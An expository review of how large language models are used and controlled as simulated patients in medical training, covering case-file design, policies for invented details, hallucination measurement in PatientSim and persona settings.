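# AI patients for clinical training: controlling large language models that play simulated patients

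## Simulated patients and how a language model plays one

A simulated patient stands in for a real one so that students of medicine, nursing or counselling can practise interviewing without putting anyone ill at risk. For about sixty years, a person who has learned the part has usually played this role. Since about 2023, teachers have also built AI patients, characters whose replies come from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model produces text by predicting one word or word fragment after another. Students type or speak to the character, and the interview runs roughly as it would in a clinic.

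### Human standardized patients

The method began in the early 1960s with the neurologist Howard Barrows. According to UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows MD introduces the 1st SP*, Barrows was making a teaching film on the neurological examination, with a model from the art department as its subject. She learned so much about the examination that he decided to teach her to play a neurological patient, and then used her to assess his students. Her character, Patty Dugger, was the first "programmed patient", as standardized patients were originally called.

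The Association of Standardized Patient Educators defines a standardized patient as "a person trained to portray a patient in realistic and repeatable ways". Repeatability matters most in examinations, where each student should face the same patient. *Standardized Patient Practices* (Howley, Gliva-McConvey and Thornton, 2009) surveyed 61 programmes, nearly all in the United States, and found that 88% used standardized patients to assess learners and 84% used them to teach small groups.

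The performers themselves are not expensive. In that survey they earned about $16 an hour for playing a case, after an average of five and a half hours' training for a first role. The job site ZipRecruiter (2026) gives an average of $15.87. If that is roughly right, American pay has hardly changed in seventeen years. *Manikins versus simulated patients in emergency medicine training* reports that one course used 54 hours of performance at €15 an hour for 36 students, or €22.50 per student.

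Most of the burden comes from the organisation needed to support the performer. The average programme in the survey by Howley and colleagues had 4.8 permanent employees, and most had dedicated rooms and video equipment. In its *Fees & Billing Hours*, McMaster University sets minimum hours for most bookings, charges in full when a session ends early, and adds mileage for work away from the main campus. A school can therefore afford a scheduled session or an examination far more easily than a repeat interview for one student on a Sunday night.

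Human actors' performances also vary. Stiff, White and colleagues (2022), in *A randomized prospective study of a hybrid rule- and data-driven virtual patient*, point out that actors grow bored or tired, and that some answer questions nobody asked to hurry the interview along. However, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MedEasy*, note that a human performer's physical presence matters most when an encounter depends on interpersonal pressure, non-verbal signals or a patient's change of attitude.

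### Computer patients with scripted answers

Computer patients are much older than language models, and the early ones were costly to make. *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models* (Cook, Overgaard and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 85% of custom-built computer patients cost more than $10,000 per case and took over sixteen months to produce.

A team at Ohio State University documented one such patient, a middle-aged man with back pain, in unusual detail. The patient's authors wrote a fixed reply to each question they expected, and the software only had to match the student's sentence to one of those questions. Jin, White and colleagues (2017), in *Combining CNNs and Pattern Matching for Question Interpretation*, counted 359 types of question in 94 student interviews. Eight types made up nearly a fifth of everything students typed, while the 265 rarest together made up another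 fifth. Hand-written patterns identified 79.8% of the questions correctly, but they handled misspellings poorly, and every new pattern made the collection harder to maintain. Undated slides from Ohio State University put the number of rules at about 3,000. Of 1,396 typed questions, the patient answered 83% correctly and 6.4% wrongly, and left 10% unanswered.

The stiffness follows from the design. The software treated most questions as if nothing had come before them, so the patient was given only one medicine to keep a student's "it" from being ambiguous. He could answer "Are you married?" but not "Have you ever been married?", because the medical author judged that telling the two apart was not worth the work. When no pattern matched, he asked the student to rephrase. With the rules-only version, Stiff and colleagues found 249 repeated questions in 2,497 turns, about one in ten. Adding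 a machine-learning classifier reduced this to 209 in 2,799.

*Semantic Similarity To Improve Question Understanding in a Virtual Patient* (Laleye, Brouquet and colleagues, 2019) describes a French virtual patient, a kindergarten teacher with abdominal pain, and uses around 1,500 handwritten rules for this single case. In the sample interview, the doctor asks twice what is happening and gets the same sentence about stomach pain both times. When the doctor asks how much paracetamol she took, the patient answers "I said two".

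Developers knew about freer alternatives to scripted dialogue and turned them down. Stiff and colleagues judged in 2022 that nobody could trust text-generating models to stay true to the facts of a case, and medical teachers wanted standard answers anyway. The designers of SOPHIE, a virtual patient for practising doctor–patient communication, kept to scripted dialogue for the same reason. *Validating a virtual human and automated feedback system* (2023) reports that they chose it over GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, because it gave more control over the conversation.

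### The move to language models

Within two years of that decision, most new work had taken the opposite approach. *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found 28 studies up to spring 2025, all but two from the preceding two years. Nearly all used OpenAI's GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and most controlled them with written instructions alone. A later review, *Artificial intelligence in undergraduate medical education clinical skills curricula* (June 2026), covers AI in clinical-skills teaching generally, and more than half of its studies concern AI patients or similar simulations. Students mostly use these simulations for low-stakes practice, often outside timetabled hours.

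Low prices partly explain this speed. Cook and colleagues paid an average of $0.51 per conversation with GPT-4 Turbo and $0.02 with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, including written feedback for the learner. Creating a new simulated patient required a one-page case description.

The University of St Andrews runs one of the larger projects. Its platform, SimPatient, uses OpenAI models to let students rehearse consultations in audio, visual or written form and then gives them feedback. The university's *From shortage to simulation* (2026) reports that about 700 St Andrews students use the platform and that around a dozen institutions in Europe, the United States and the Middle East are piloting it. These figures measure uptake and come from the university's own alumni pages. One character, Cameron, is an elderly man from rural Scotland with a strong accent, who has had heart "flutters" for months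 and does not want to trouble the doctor. The team wants characters like him because its pool of actors lacks such variety. Sandhya Duggal, a lecturer on the project, still prefers real people where the school can get them. In August 2025, OpenAI Academy's *Andrew O'Malley (Medicine)* (2025) presented the St Andrews simulator under an earlier name, TIPS. A separate research system is also called SimPatient.

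Counselling teachers use simulated clients too. OpenAI's *Practice before the stakes are real*, a newsletter for educators, describes some that Carlos Castañeda configured for students at two American universities. Undergraduates practise with a client who is homesick or lacks motivation, and graduate students with more ambiguous cases.

Developers also build simulated patients to test medical chatbots and decision tools before clinics adopt them. The methods overlap heavily with those used for clinical training, but a simulated patient that is good enough for testing software may not be good for training clinicians.

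### One turn of the conversation

An invented example of a simulated patient is a 62-year-old grocery worker who has had a dry cough for three months. She has smoked for most of her life, takes a tablet for blood pressure, and is afraid she has cancer. A learner opens with "What brings you in today?" and she answers, "It's this cough. Three months now, and nothing ever comes up." When the learner asks whether she smokes, she says, "I've cut down."

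To produce that last reply, the software assembles a text called the prompt and sends it to the model. In the simplest design, the model retains nothing from the previous turn, so each prompt must include the instructions and everything else that matters.

Fixed instructions usually come at the top: play a patient, answer in a sentence or two, do not offer a diagnosis, and do not step out of the role. These can be the same for every patient in a collection. Next comes the case file, which contains the clinical facts the patient has to keep to. For the grocery worker, it would list the cough, how long it has lasted, the absence of phlegm, the cigarettes and the tablet. The persona follows, and describes how she behaves and speaks. She uses plain words, is somewhat embarrassed about smoking, and has a fear she does not readily name.

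Real projects differ mainly in how they fill these slots. *A Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT)–Powered Chatbot as a Simulated Patient* (January 2024) combined behavioural instructions with an "illness script", a structured summary of the case. Most of the chatbot's answers were medically plausible and agreed with the script. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026) used transcripts of 44 respiratory cases to fill in a template of symptoms, medical history and social history, added lines of context before and after, and gave the result to GPT-4o without any sample dialogue.

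The software adds the conversation so far after the case and persona, followed by the learner's new question. All of this has to fit into the context window, the most text the model can process at once. A clinic interview fits easily into the windows of current models. However, text in the window doesn't always influence the model's replies, and over a long conversation the character can drift back towards sounding like a helpful assistant.

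The model then calculates a probability for every word fragment that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. A number called temperature sets how random each draw is. Near zero, the software almost always draws the most likely fragment, and at higher values it draws less likely ones more often. The GPT-4o patients ran at the default of 1.0. At that setting, two learners who ask the grocery worker the same question will probably get different wording, and may get different content. This matters because standardized patients are meant to be consistent. Cook and colleagues had physicians score AI patients' conversations and found that the scores were poorly reproducible, mostly because the model's performance varied rather than because of differences between raters.

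Finally, the software stores the reply and includes it in the input for the next turn. If the grocery worker has just mentioned a husband who isn't in her case file, the model will tend to build on that detail in later replies.

Unlike these steps, which change only the text the model receives, fine-tuning changes the model's numerical settings by training it further on chosen examples, such as recorded interviews. Few teams have fine-tuned their models. In *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training* (March 2026), for example, the researchers wrote one set of scripts, trained four students with acting experience to perform them, and gave the same scripts to an unmodified DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model.

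A system can also use more than one model to produce a reply. In MedEasy, Gao and colleagues' training system, one component matches the learner's question to a list of predefined intents, such as asking about medicines. A second component then writes the reply from the case facts for that intent. The learner sees findings from physical examinations and tests only after choosing to carry them out. This resembles the old question-matching, except that a model writes each answer anew.

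### What the designer controls, and where the aims collide

A designer sets the facts, the persona, and disclosure, meaning which facts the patient offers freely and which she holds back until the learner asks for or earns them. It helps to treat these separately because a reply can get two right and the third wrong. If the grocery worker reports "a forty pack-year history", the fact may be correct, but pack-years are a doctor's unit for lifetime smoking, and she wouldn't use the term. If she announces her fear of cancer in her first sentence, the fact and the persona may both be right, but the learner no longer has to draw the fear out. For a teacher starting from scratch, OpenAI recommends a written brief with facts that the patient reveals only when asked and details that the model must not invent.

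Teachers want a patient who obeys those settings, stays the same person throughout, and behaves as a patient would. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) lists failures that roughly match these goals: invented facts and wrong clinical details, inconsistent character, and unrealistic behaviour. According to *Application of Large Language Models in Medical Training Evaluation* (January 2025), answers should agree with the medical record and be neither too vague nor too detailed, two demands that can conflict.

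Suppose the learner asks the grocery worker who lives with her, and her file contains nothing on the subject. A patient restricted to the file has to dodge the question or say she doesn't know, which is unrealistic because a real person would know whether she lives alone. A patient with more freedom mentions a husband, which improves the interview. Then the learner asks which blood-pressure tablet she takes. This isn't in the file either, and the model, with the same freedom, answers "lisinopril". Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a type of drug well known for causing a dry cough. The case now has a second plausible explanation that its author never intended, and a learner who pursues it is reasoning well but may still lose marks.

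"Stick to the file" and "talk naturally" are both poor instructions on their own. Scripted patients kept strictly to the file. Stiff and colleagues recorded a student asking a scripted patient with back pain what he considered his biggest strengths, and the right response for that system was to say it had not understood. A language model will answer the question, but everything in its answer will be made up.

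The other aims conflict less visibly. A model can follow the setting "afraid of cancer" so closely that the grocery worker brings up cancer when the learner asks about her shifts. Her answer fits the setting and is perfectly consistent, but it isn't much like a real patient's. Real patients also misremember. Someone who first says "three months" and later "since before Christmas" may be entirely believable, yet a checker comparing the two statements could count a contradiction. Unless the designer specified a poor memory, nobody can tell whether the vagueness is part of the character or a software fault.

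How much a simulated patient can improvise depends on the use. An examiner needs every candidate to hear the same clinical facts and can accept somewhat stiff dialogue to ensure this. When a student is practising alone, it does no harm if the model invents a husband for the patient. Leaving a tablet unnamed is a problem in both settings, but the case writer can easily fix it by writing down the name.

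## Writing the case and limiting what the patient may invent

Once the case file names the grocery worker's blood-pressure tablet, a learner can still ask when she started taking it, at what dose, and whether she takes anything else. No author can answer every such question in advance, so the author also has to decide what the model should do when the file doesn't contain the answer.

### What goes into a case file

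Most case files follow the headings of an ordinary medical history. The example in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, a University of Texas at Dallas comparison of ten models, covers the main complaint, other symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, immunisations, family history, smoking and drinking, home, work and travel. Its patient, who is much like the grocery worker, works in a local grocery store, has smoked for forty years, has a cough and takes lisinopril.

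Annotators filled in this file from the transcript of an interview with a human simulated patient, so it lacks anything the interviewer didn't ask about. It also lists possible weight gain under one heading and a loss of five pounds under another. The AI patient contradicts her file whichever one she mentions, and a better model would not fix this.

Other patient files start with less information. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which tests an AI doctor, each simulated heart patient started as a heart tracing, an age and a sex. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, then searched the web and added symptoms, family history and risk factors that fit the condition. Inventing facts at this stage is safer than doing so during the interview, because a clinician can read them first and every learner gets the same ones.

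How the case author organises the facts also seems to matter. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (2026), two psychology experts interviewed two versions of the same 30 simulated psychiatric patients, one working from the raw case text and the other from a structured profile, without knowing which was which. The structured version scored 4.50 for quality, compared with 3.83 for the raw-text version, and the experts' first diagnosis matched the intended one in 29 cases, compared with 24. The largest gains were in how the patients expressed themselves and how realistically they disclosed information, so the profile changed their behaviour as well as the facts they gave.

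### PatientSim's 24 items

*PATIENTSIM* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of emergency-department patients, unrelated to the St Andrews platform SimPatient. The simulator draws its cases from MIMIC, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital that researchers can apply to use. Each patient profile has 24 items.

| Part of the hospital record | Items taken from it |
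|---|---|
| Patient and admission tables | Age, marital status, insurance |
| Emergency-department tables | Gender, race, means of arrival, main complaint, pain score, medicines, diagnosis, disposition (where the patient went next) |
| Discharge notes | Present illness, past medical history, family history, allergies, medical devices, occupation, living situation, children, exercise, tobacco, alcohol, illicit drugs, sexual history |

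The team first limited the records to emergency visits with a single diagnosis code, then excluded patients with more than fifteen medicines and notes that mentioned coma or slurred speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the thirteen items in the bottom row from the discharge notes and was told to leave out test results and anything that happened after arrival. The same model rated from 1 to 5 how well each profile fitted the recorded diagnosis, and the team discarded profiles that scored below 3. This left 170 patients with one of five conditions: heart attack, pneumonia, urinary tract infection, intestinal obstruction or stroke. The team chose conditions that a doctor can tell apart by interview alone because it had no reliable way to generate test results.

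In the last step, Gemini filled the remaining blanks about lifestyle, such as occupation, exercise, smoking and drinking, with guesses that suited the rest of the profile. The prompt included race and insurance, so the guesses may follow stereotypes. Kyung and colleagues argue that such details add realism and don't usually affect critical outcomes. That is hard to accept for smoking when the cases include heart attacks and pneumonia. The guesses also affect the later fact-checks, because nothing in the profile distinguishes an invented smoking habit from a recorded one, and a simulated patient who repeats it counts as accurate.

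### What only the record knows

A hospital record contains information the patient doesn't know. PatientSim's prompt includes the diagnosis and the disposition to help the model portray how ill the patient is, but instructs it not to reveal either directly.

That instruction may not be enough. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) modified PatientSim to give vaguer answers, and two physicians read ten complete interviews. They found the vagueness believable but noticed patients offering their own diagnoses, for example that a symptom "seems related to my previous clot problem". Real patients also theorise like this, so the remark doesn't prove that the diagnosis leaked from the prompt, but nobody can rule out a leak while the prompt contains the diagnosis. The scenarios in *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* omit the final diagnosis, which removes the doubt but gives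 the model less to act on.

Test results need the same separation. An early prompt in *Integrating Physician Diagnostic Logic into Large Language Models* (2024) told the simulated patient to give the doctor the results whenever the doctor recommended a test, which no real patient could do. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), the patient model chooses which photograph to send by its filename and date, and the software delivers the file without showing the model the image. That system also gives the model a summary and an agenda for the consultation, but the clinical record takes precedence wherever they disagree with it.

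The simulator in *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) splits the patient's profile into short units and uses at most three per reply, so the software can more easily log which facts the patient has revealed.

### When the file has no answer

A learner may ask about something the patient's file doesn't cover, such as whether the grocery worker has ever coughed up blood. Designers have tried three policies for such questions.

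The most cautious option is to have the patient say she doesn't know. This adds nothing false, but Kyung and colleagues object that such answers cut off lines of questioning the learner should be able to pursue.

A second policy is to assume that anything unlisted is normal. The patient in *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) chooses from a list of prepared answers and replies in the negative to any question the list doesn't cover. An answer like "No, never" sounds natural, but it is also a clinical finding and can make lung cancer somewhat less likely. The policy is therefore sound only if the case lists every abnormal finding. It also doesn't help with questions that have no normal or negative answer, such as what the patient's husband does for a living.

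PatientSim follows the third policy and lets the model invent plausible details. The conversation flows best this way, but the invented details may be biased. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated psychiatric patients' questionnaire answers with those of real people who had the same total score. The simulated answers clustered at whatever severity the prompt implied. If the same happens in interviews, a model that knows the diagnosis will fill each gap in the case with a symptom that fits the diagnosis, and learners will meet patients who are more typical than real ones.

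The author can use different policies within a case. In the Texas file, the author can put one of four labels in any field that lacks a fact. The replies below are invented examples of how the patient might answer a learner who asks about lung disease in the family.

| Label in the field | What the model must do | Possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to the patient | Say that the patient has no information | "I don't know. Nobody ever told me." |
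| The patient is unsure | Answer with uncertainty | "There might have been something. I'm not certain." |
| Absent in the patient | Deny it | "No, nobody." |
| Unknown to the transcript | Make up a relevant answer | "My mother had asthma." |

The model may invent details only under the last label, which in the printed example covers the patient's name, age and immunisations. A made-up name does no harm, but age matters in almost every diagnosis. The patient's forty years of smoking narrow the range of possible ages, but two learners using the same file could still interview a woman of 56 and a woman of 75.

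The labels also apply only to whole fields. The medicines field in that example contains only the word "lisinopril". Since the field isn't empty, it has no label, so the model has no instruction about the dose or starting date.

### Checking every sentence

Letting PatientSim improvise made it necessary to measure what it made up. Kyung and colleagues ran 52 profiles, all with a neutral personality and a good memory, and had GPT-4o mini play the doctor. Gemini 2.5 Flash served as an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. It took each sentence of the patient's through four steps:

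1. Decide whether the sentence gives information. Greetings, expressions of emotion, questions and comments on the conversation drop out here.
2. List the profile items that the sentence touches.
3. Decide, for each of those items, whether the sentence agrees with it, conflicts with it or does neither.
4. Decide separately whether the sentence contains anything the profile doesn't state. If it does, rate how plausible it is from 1 to 4.

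A sentence counts as "supported" if it agrees or conflicts with at least one item in the patient's profile. A supported sentence can therefore be false, and one that conflicts with the profile is called a contradiction. A sentence with any new detail is "unsupported", and the new detail is called an unsupported addition.

Call the number of information sentences N, the supported ones S, the contradictions among them C, and the sentences with an addition U. Then:

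- contradiction rate = C ÷ S
- addition rate = U ÷ N

For Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, N was 2,087, S was 1,654, C was 31 and U was 817. These totals give a contradiction rate of 1.9% and an addition rate of 39.1%. The paper reports an addition rate of 38.7%, probably because it averages over interviews.

S and U add up to 2,471, which is 384 more than the number of sentences, so at least 384 sentences must be both supported and unsupported. This is possible because steps 3 and 4 check for different things. "I take aspirin every day" agrees with a profile that lists aspirin, but adds a frequency that the profile lacks. Nearly half of the sentences with additions were mixed in this way, which makes the additions easy to miss when reading a transcript.

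| Model playing the patient (results published October 2025) | Contradictions among supported sentences | Information sentences with an addition | Plausibility of additions, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 38.7% | 3.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 31.6% | 3.95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.2% | 42.8% | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.2% | 40.7% | 3.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 3.2% | 41.6% | 3.91 |
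| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.6% | 46.8% | 3.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.6% | 48.8% | 3.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.1% | 45.3% | 3.86 |

The two smallest models contradicted their profiles most often. All eight often added details that their profiles did not contain. These models are older than the ones on sale in December 2026, so contradictions have probably become rarer. The added details may still be as common, because the design encourages them.

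The contradiction rates are imprecise. Measured against 411 sentences that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge's decisions about agreement and conflict were 98% accurate, so its 2% error rate is about as large as the best models' contradiction rates. The published formula also counts a sentence as accurate if it agrees with any one item, even if it conflicts with another. But many of Llama's contradictions were trivial. The largest group was eight cases involving patients with a recorded pain score of zero, some of whom had come in with pain that had since eased. Others came from profiles that contradicted themselves, such as one of a widowed patient who was caring for a spouse.

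The addition rate depends heavily on the judge. Gemini found 86% of the additions that the researchers had marked by hand, whereas GPT-4o found 64%. After allowing for false alarms, GPT-4o would have reported roughly 30% fewer additions than Gemini. The rules are also strict, so "sharp pain" counts as an addition if the profile lists only "pain". But they treat the lists of allergies, family history, medical devices and medicines as complete, so a patient who denies an unlisted allergy has added nothing.

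Kyung and colleagues also checked whole interviews by having a model rebuild the patient's profile from the conversation alone, then comparing the result with the original. Coverage is the share of profile items that appear in both versions, and consistency is a score out of 4 for how closely the shared items match. With Llama 3.3 70B as the patient, coverage was 73% and consistency was 3.43. Coverage ranged from 53% for social history to 89% for the current illness, mostly because doctors ask less about jobs and exercise.

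Four general practitioners then rated the additions made by Llama 3.3 70B, with three reading each interview. Their average rating was 3.91 out of 4, and the strictest averaged 3.78. Each spent about six minutes per interview, including reading the profile, and an interview had around sixteen marked sentences.

### A plausible date that changes the diagnosis

A rating of 3.91 seems to settle the matter. The grocery worker shows why it doesn't.

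Suppose the case author avoids the earlier mistake by writing "lisinopril" in the medicines field, but adds nothing more. The intended lesson is that a new cough in a long-term smoker needs a chest X-ray. The learner asks the patient when she started the tablet, and the model answers, "About three months ago." Her cough also began three months ago. Because cough is a known side effect of lisinopril, the matching dates make the drug a strong explanation, and a sensible learner might suggest changing the tablet and waiting.

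PatientSim's check would probably pass this answer. The answer relates to the medicines item in the profile and agrees with it, because she does take lisinopril. The date is new, so the answer also counts as an addition and gets a plausibility rating. That rating would be 3 or 4, because a woman of 62 may well have started a blood-pressure tablet three months ago and nothing in the profile contradicts it. "Six years ago" would score just as well, but it would make the drug a much less likely cause.

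The rating measures whether a statement fits the patient, not how much it changes what a doctor should conclude. An invention that fits can even do more harm than an absurd one, which a learner would question. The yes-or-no checklist in *VeriSim* (2026) has separate items for symptoms missing from the file, medically impossible claims, and diagnoses or other facts that only a physician would know, but none of these covers a starting date.

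A case writer can catch the problem before any learner does. For each detail that the file leaves out, try two believable answers and ask whether a clinician would order the likely diagnoses differently. If so, the detail belongs in the file. For the grocery worker, the field might read:

> Medicines: She takes one 10 mg lisinopril tablet every morning for high blood pressure. She started it six years ago, and the dose hasn't changed. She takes no other medicines, prescribed or over-the-counter. She calls lisinopril "my blood pressure pill" and would have to check the box for the dose.

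The third sentence makes the field a complete list, so the model can answer "no" to further questions about medicines without inventing anything. The last sentence separates what the patient knows from what appears only in the record. An author who wants the side effect to be a competing explanation can write "three months ago" instead and adjust the marking scheme. The author can leave her husband's job blank.

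### The published range of 0.31% to 5%

*Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lebai Lutfi, 2026), a systematic review of 39 studies, gives a range of 0.31% to 5% for the rate of hallucination (false or invented output from a language model), but the two ends of that range measure different things.

The lower end comes from Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Inquiry-Diagnosis Relationship with Advanced Patient Simulators*. They counted the share of the patient's turns that contradicted the medical record, with GPT-4o as the judge. An addition that the record neither contains nor rules out didn't count. They reported three results:

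- 4.97% for Qwen2.5-72B without further training
- 3.71% for AgentClinic, a different system that runs on GPT-4
- 0.31% for Qwen2.5-72B after fine-tuning on patient dialogues

The review presents 3.71% and 0.31% as one model's results before and after fine-tuning, but they come from different models. The model that reached 0.31% started at 4.97%, so it improved more than the review suggests. Elsewhere the review attributes the 0.31% to GPT-4o, which was the judge. It also attributes the 4.97% to two other systems, but Liu and colleagues report the same figure, and the same human-likeness score of 28%, for untrained Qwen.

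The review cites *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* for rates below 5%, but that study measured hallucinations by the AI doctor, not the patient. It scored each conversation yes or no for whether the doctor fabricated any information, including details the patient never provided.

Error rates per turn can't be compared directly with error rates per conversation. Clinicians' interviews with PatientSim averaged about 18 turns. If errors were independent, a simulated patient that contradicted the record in 0.31% of turns would do so at least once in about 5% of such interviews, and one that did so in 4.97% of turns would in about 60%. The review links the 0.31% to conversations of up to five rounds, but that limit applied to a separate diagnosis experiment. Liu and colleagues don't report how long the conversations in their hallucination test were.

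Li and Lebai Lutfi recommend a 5% limit for virtual patients. PatientSim with Llama 3.3 70B would be well under that limit if it applied to contradictions (1.9%), but far over it if it applied to additions (38.7%).

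## Setting the patient's personality, language and memory

The case file sets the facts about the grocery worker, such as a cough that began three months ago. These facts stay the same whether her persona is cheerful, suspicious or barely able to follow English, but the persona affects how she conveys them to a learner.

### From a label to behaviour

Maaz, Palaganas and colleagues (2025), in *A guide to prompt design*, warn teachers that a request giving only a condition, an age and a sex may produce a vague patient script. They advise specifying the content, tone, emotions and attitude of the replies. A label such as "distrustful" is also too vague on its own, because it leaves open how the patient responds when someone asks about her cough, and a model trained to be helpful will tend to answer politely and in full.

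Kyung and colleagues therefore wrote each personality in PatientSim, their simulator of emergency patients, as a list of things to do. The distrustful patient doubts the doctor's knowledge, questions the doctor's intentions, refuses questions that seem unnecessary, and cites friends or websites as better authorities. The overly positive patient stays cheerful and describes symptoms as milder than they are. Here is how the grocery worker might answer "How long have you had this cough?" under each persona, in invented replies:

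| Persona | Reply |
|---|---|
| Distrustful | "Three months. Why, what difference does that make?" |
| Overly positive | "Oh, about three months. It's nothing much, just a dry little cough." |

Both replies include the same date, but the learner's task differs. The learner has to give the distrustful patient a reason for the question, but has to notice that three months is a long time for a cough the cheerful patient calls "nothing much".

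Psychologists more often describe personality with a few broad traits. The Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and a similar model, HEXACO, has a sixth dimension for honesty and humility. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Schlager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose patients are built on the HEXACO dimensions. A trait model helps designers create many different patients, because they can vary each trait separately. Too little variety is a common complaint about AI patients.

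Kyung and colleagues rejected the Big Five personality traits because they are broad and affect a consultation only indirectly. This seems right for teaching. A disagreeable patient might argue with the doctor, or might say little and never come back, and a learner needs to practise for these separately. Designers who start from broad traits also still have to turn them into behaviour before the model can use them.

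A third approach starts from how people behave under stress. Bodonhelyi, Stegemann-Philipps and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Challenging Patient Interactions*, took two difficult styles from the family therapist Virginia Satir. The "accuser" is confrontational and hides insecurity behind dominance, while the "rationalizer" is detached and reasons at length. Both patients ran on GPT-4, and the team added several things to the usual case and persona:

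- a standing note that kept reinforcing the patient's tone and behaviour
- a prewritten first message to set the mood
- private thoughts and feelings that only the model could see
- rules for stubbornness, with sample sentences showing when the patient may give way

Under the stubbornness rules, both patients denied that their symptoms had a psychological cause, avoided talking about family problems and doubted that therapy would help. Rules for when a patient becomes less resistant are disclosure rules.

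Psychotherapy professionals correctly identified both styles and rated the authenticity of the accuser at 3.8 out of 5 and the rationalizer at 3.7. Software that scores the emotional tone of text from 0 to 9 gave the accuser 3.1 and the rationalizer a more neutral 4.0. Tone scoring is a simple way to confirm that two personas differ, but it can't show that either one resembles a patient, since two caricatures would also differ.

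### PatientSim's four settings

| Setting | Options | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Personality | Neutral, distrustful, impatient, overanxious, overly positive, verbose | Attitude and manner |
| Language | Basic, intermediate, advanced | Vocabulary, grammar and which questions the patient understands |
| Memory of medical history | High, low | Whether the patient remembers illnesses, operations and medicines |
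| Confusion | Normal, high | Whether the answers relate to the questions |

Six personalities, three language levels and two memory levels make 36 combinations. The highly confused patient is the 37th persona and always has a neutral personality, intermediate English and a good memory. This patient first gives unrelated answers or returns to the same pain whatever the question, then becomes clearer every four or five turns if the doctor is reassuring.

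The language levels come from the Common European Framework of Reference, a standard scale for foreign-language ability. Each patient's prompt includes a random sample of everyday and medical words that the patient does or doesn't know, so two basic speakers will struggle with different words. A basic speaker answers a hard question with something like "What?" until the doctor simplifies it, which gives the learner practice in rephrasing.

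Language and medical knowledge need separate settings, but the advanced level combines them. Its description gives the patient "expert-level knowledge of medical topics" as well as fluent English, although many eloquent people know no medicine. One sample patient at this level describes his fluid intake as "adequate" and says when his Foley catheter was last changed. A grocery worker with this setting could easily report her smoking in pack-years.

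The personas don't depend on PatientSim's hospital records. *MoBayes* (2026), which tests a diagnostic system, uses the same four settings with different case profiles and a newer model, GPT-5.4-nano.

### Models that cannot play an unpleasant patient

Kyung and colleagues had eight models play 108 patients each, with GPT-4o mini as the doctor. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated how well each patient matched the assigned persona on a scale of 1 to 4. The last column gives the average of the scores for the four settings and for overall realism.

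| Model playing the patient (results published October 2025) | Distrustful | Impatient | Overanxious | Low memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.88 | 3.57 | 3.68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.76 | 2.76 | 4.00 | 3.59 | 3.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.71 | 3.29 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 3.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.00 | 3.76 | 4.00 | 3.31 | 3.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.24 | 3.18 | 4.00 | 3.43 | 3.54 |
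| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.71 | 2.18 | 4.00 | 3.25 | 3.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.88 | 1.94 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 3.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 4.00 | 3.41 | 4.00 | 2.92 | 3.31 |

Average scores are a poor basis for choosing a model. GPT-4o mini came second overall but played distrustful and impatient patients badly. All eight models could play an anxious patient, but five scored below 3 for distrust. All eight also scored lower for patients with a poor memory (below 3.6) than for patients with a good one (at least 3.94).

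Kyung and colleagues suggest that training models to be safe and helpful makes it hard for them to act hostile or vague. This is a conjecture, since they didn't compare models with and without such training. In their own table, Llama 3.1 70B scored 2.71 for distrust and Llama 3.3 70B scored 4.00, even though the two models are the same size and the same company trained both for safety. Safety training may still play a part, but it doesn't prevent a model from playing a distrustful patient convincingly. A teacher whose simulated patient is too nice should try another model before rewriting the prompt, and should run new tests on current models.

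PatientSim's four general practitioners also interviewed patients played by Llama 3.3 70B, the model with the best average. Each doctor spent 10 to 15 minutes with each of 27 patients, for a total of 108 dialogues. Their ratings averaged 3.89 out of 4 across six criteria: the four settings, realism and usefulness for teaching. Usefulness averaged 3.75.

These scores are high partly because the doctors read the persona description before rating. Judging whether behaviour fits a known label is easier than recognising distrust without being told to expect it. Gemini's scores for the same conversations usually matched the doctors' for personality, but much less often for language level or realism. The language and realism scores in the model comparison are therefore less reliable than those for personality.

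### Personalities in virtual reality

In *When Avatars Have Personality* (Dollis, Brito and colleagues, 2025), physicians wearing headsets spoke with AI patients in Brazilian Portuguese in a virtual consulting room. GPT-4o-mini wrote the patients' replies. The five personalities drew on the Big Five traits, but the prompts spelled out behaviour such as terse answers, repeated complaints or requests for reassurance.

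Four physicians each met two patients for up to five minutes. One was a white woman with acid reflux, extroverted and anxious, and the other was a Black man with dengue, introverted and calm. The patients differed in disease, sex and race as well as personality, so no difference between them can be attributed to personality alone.

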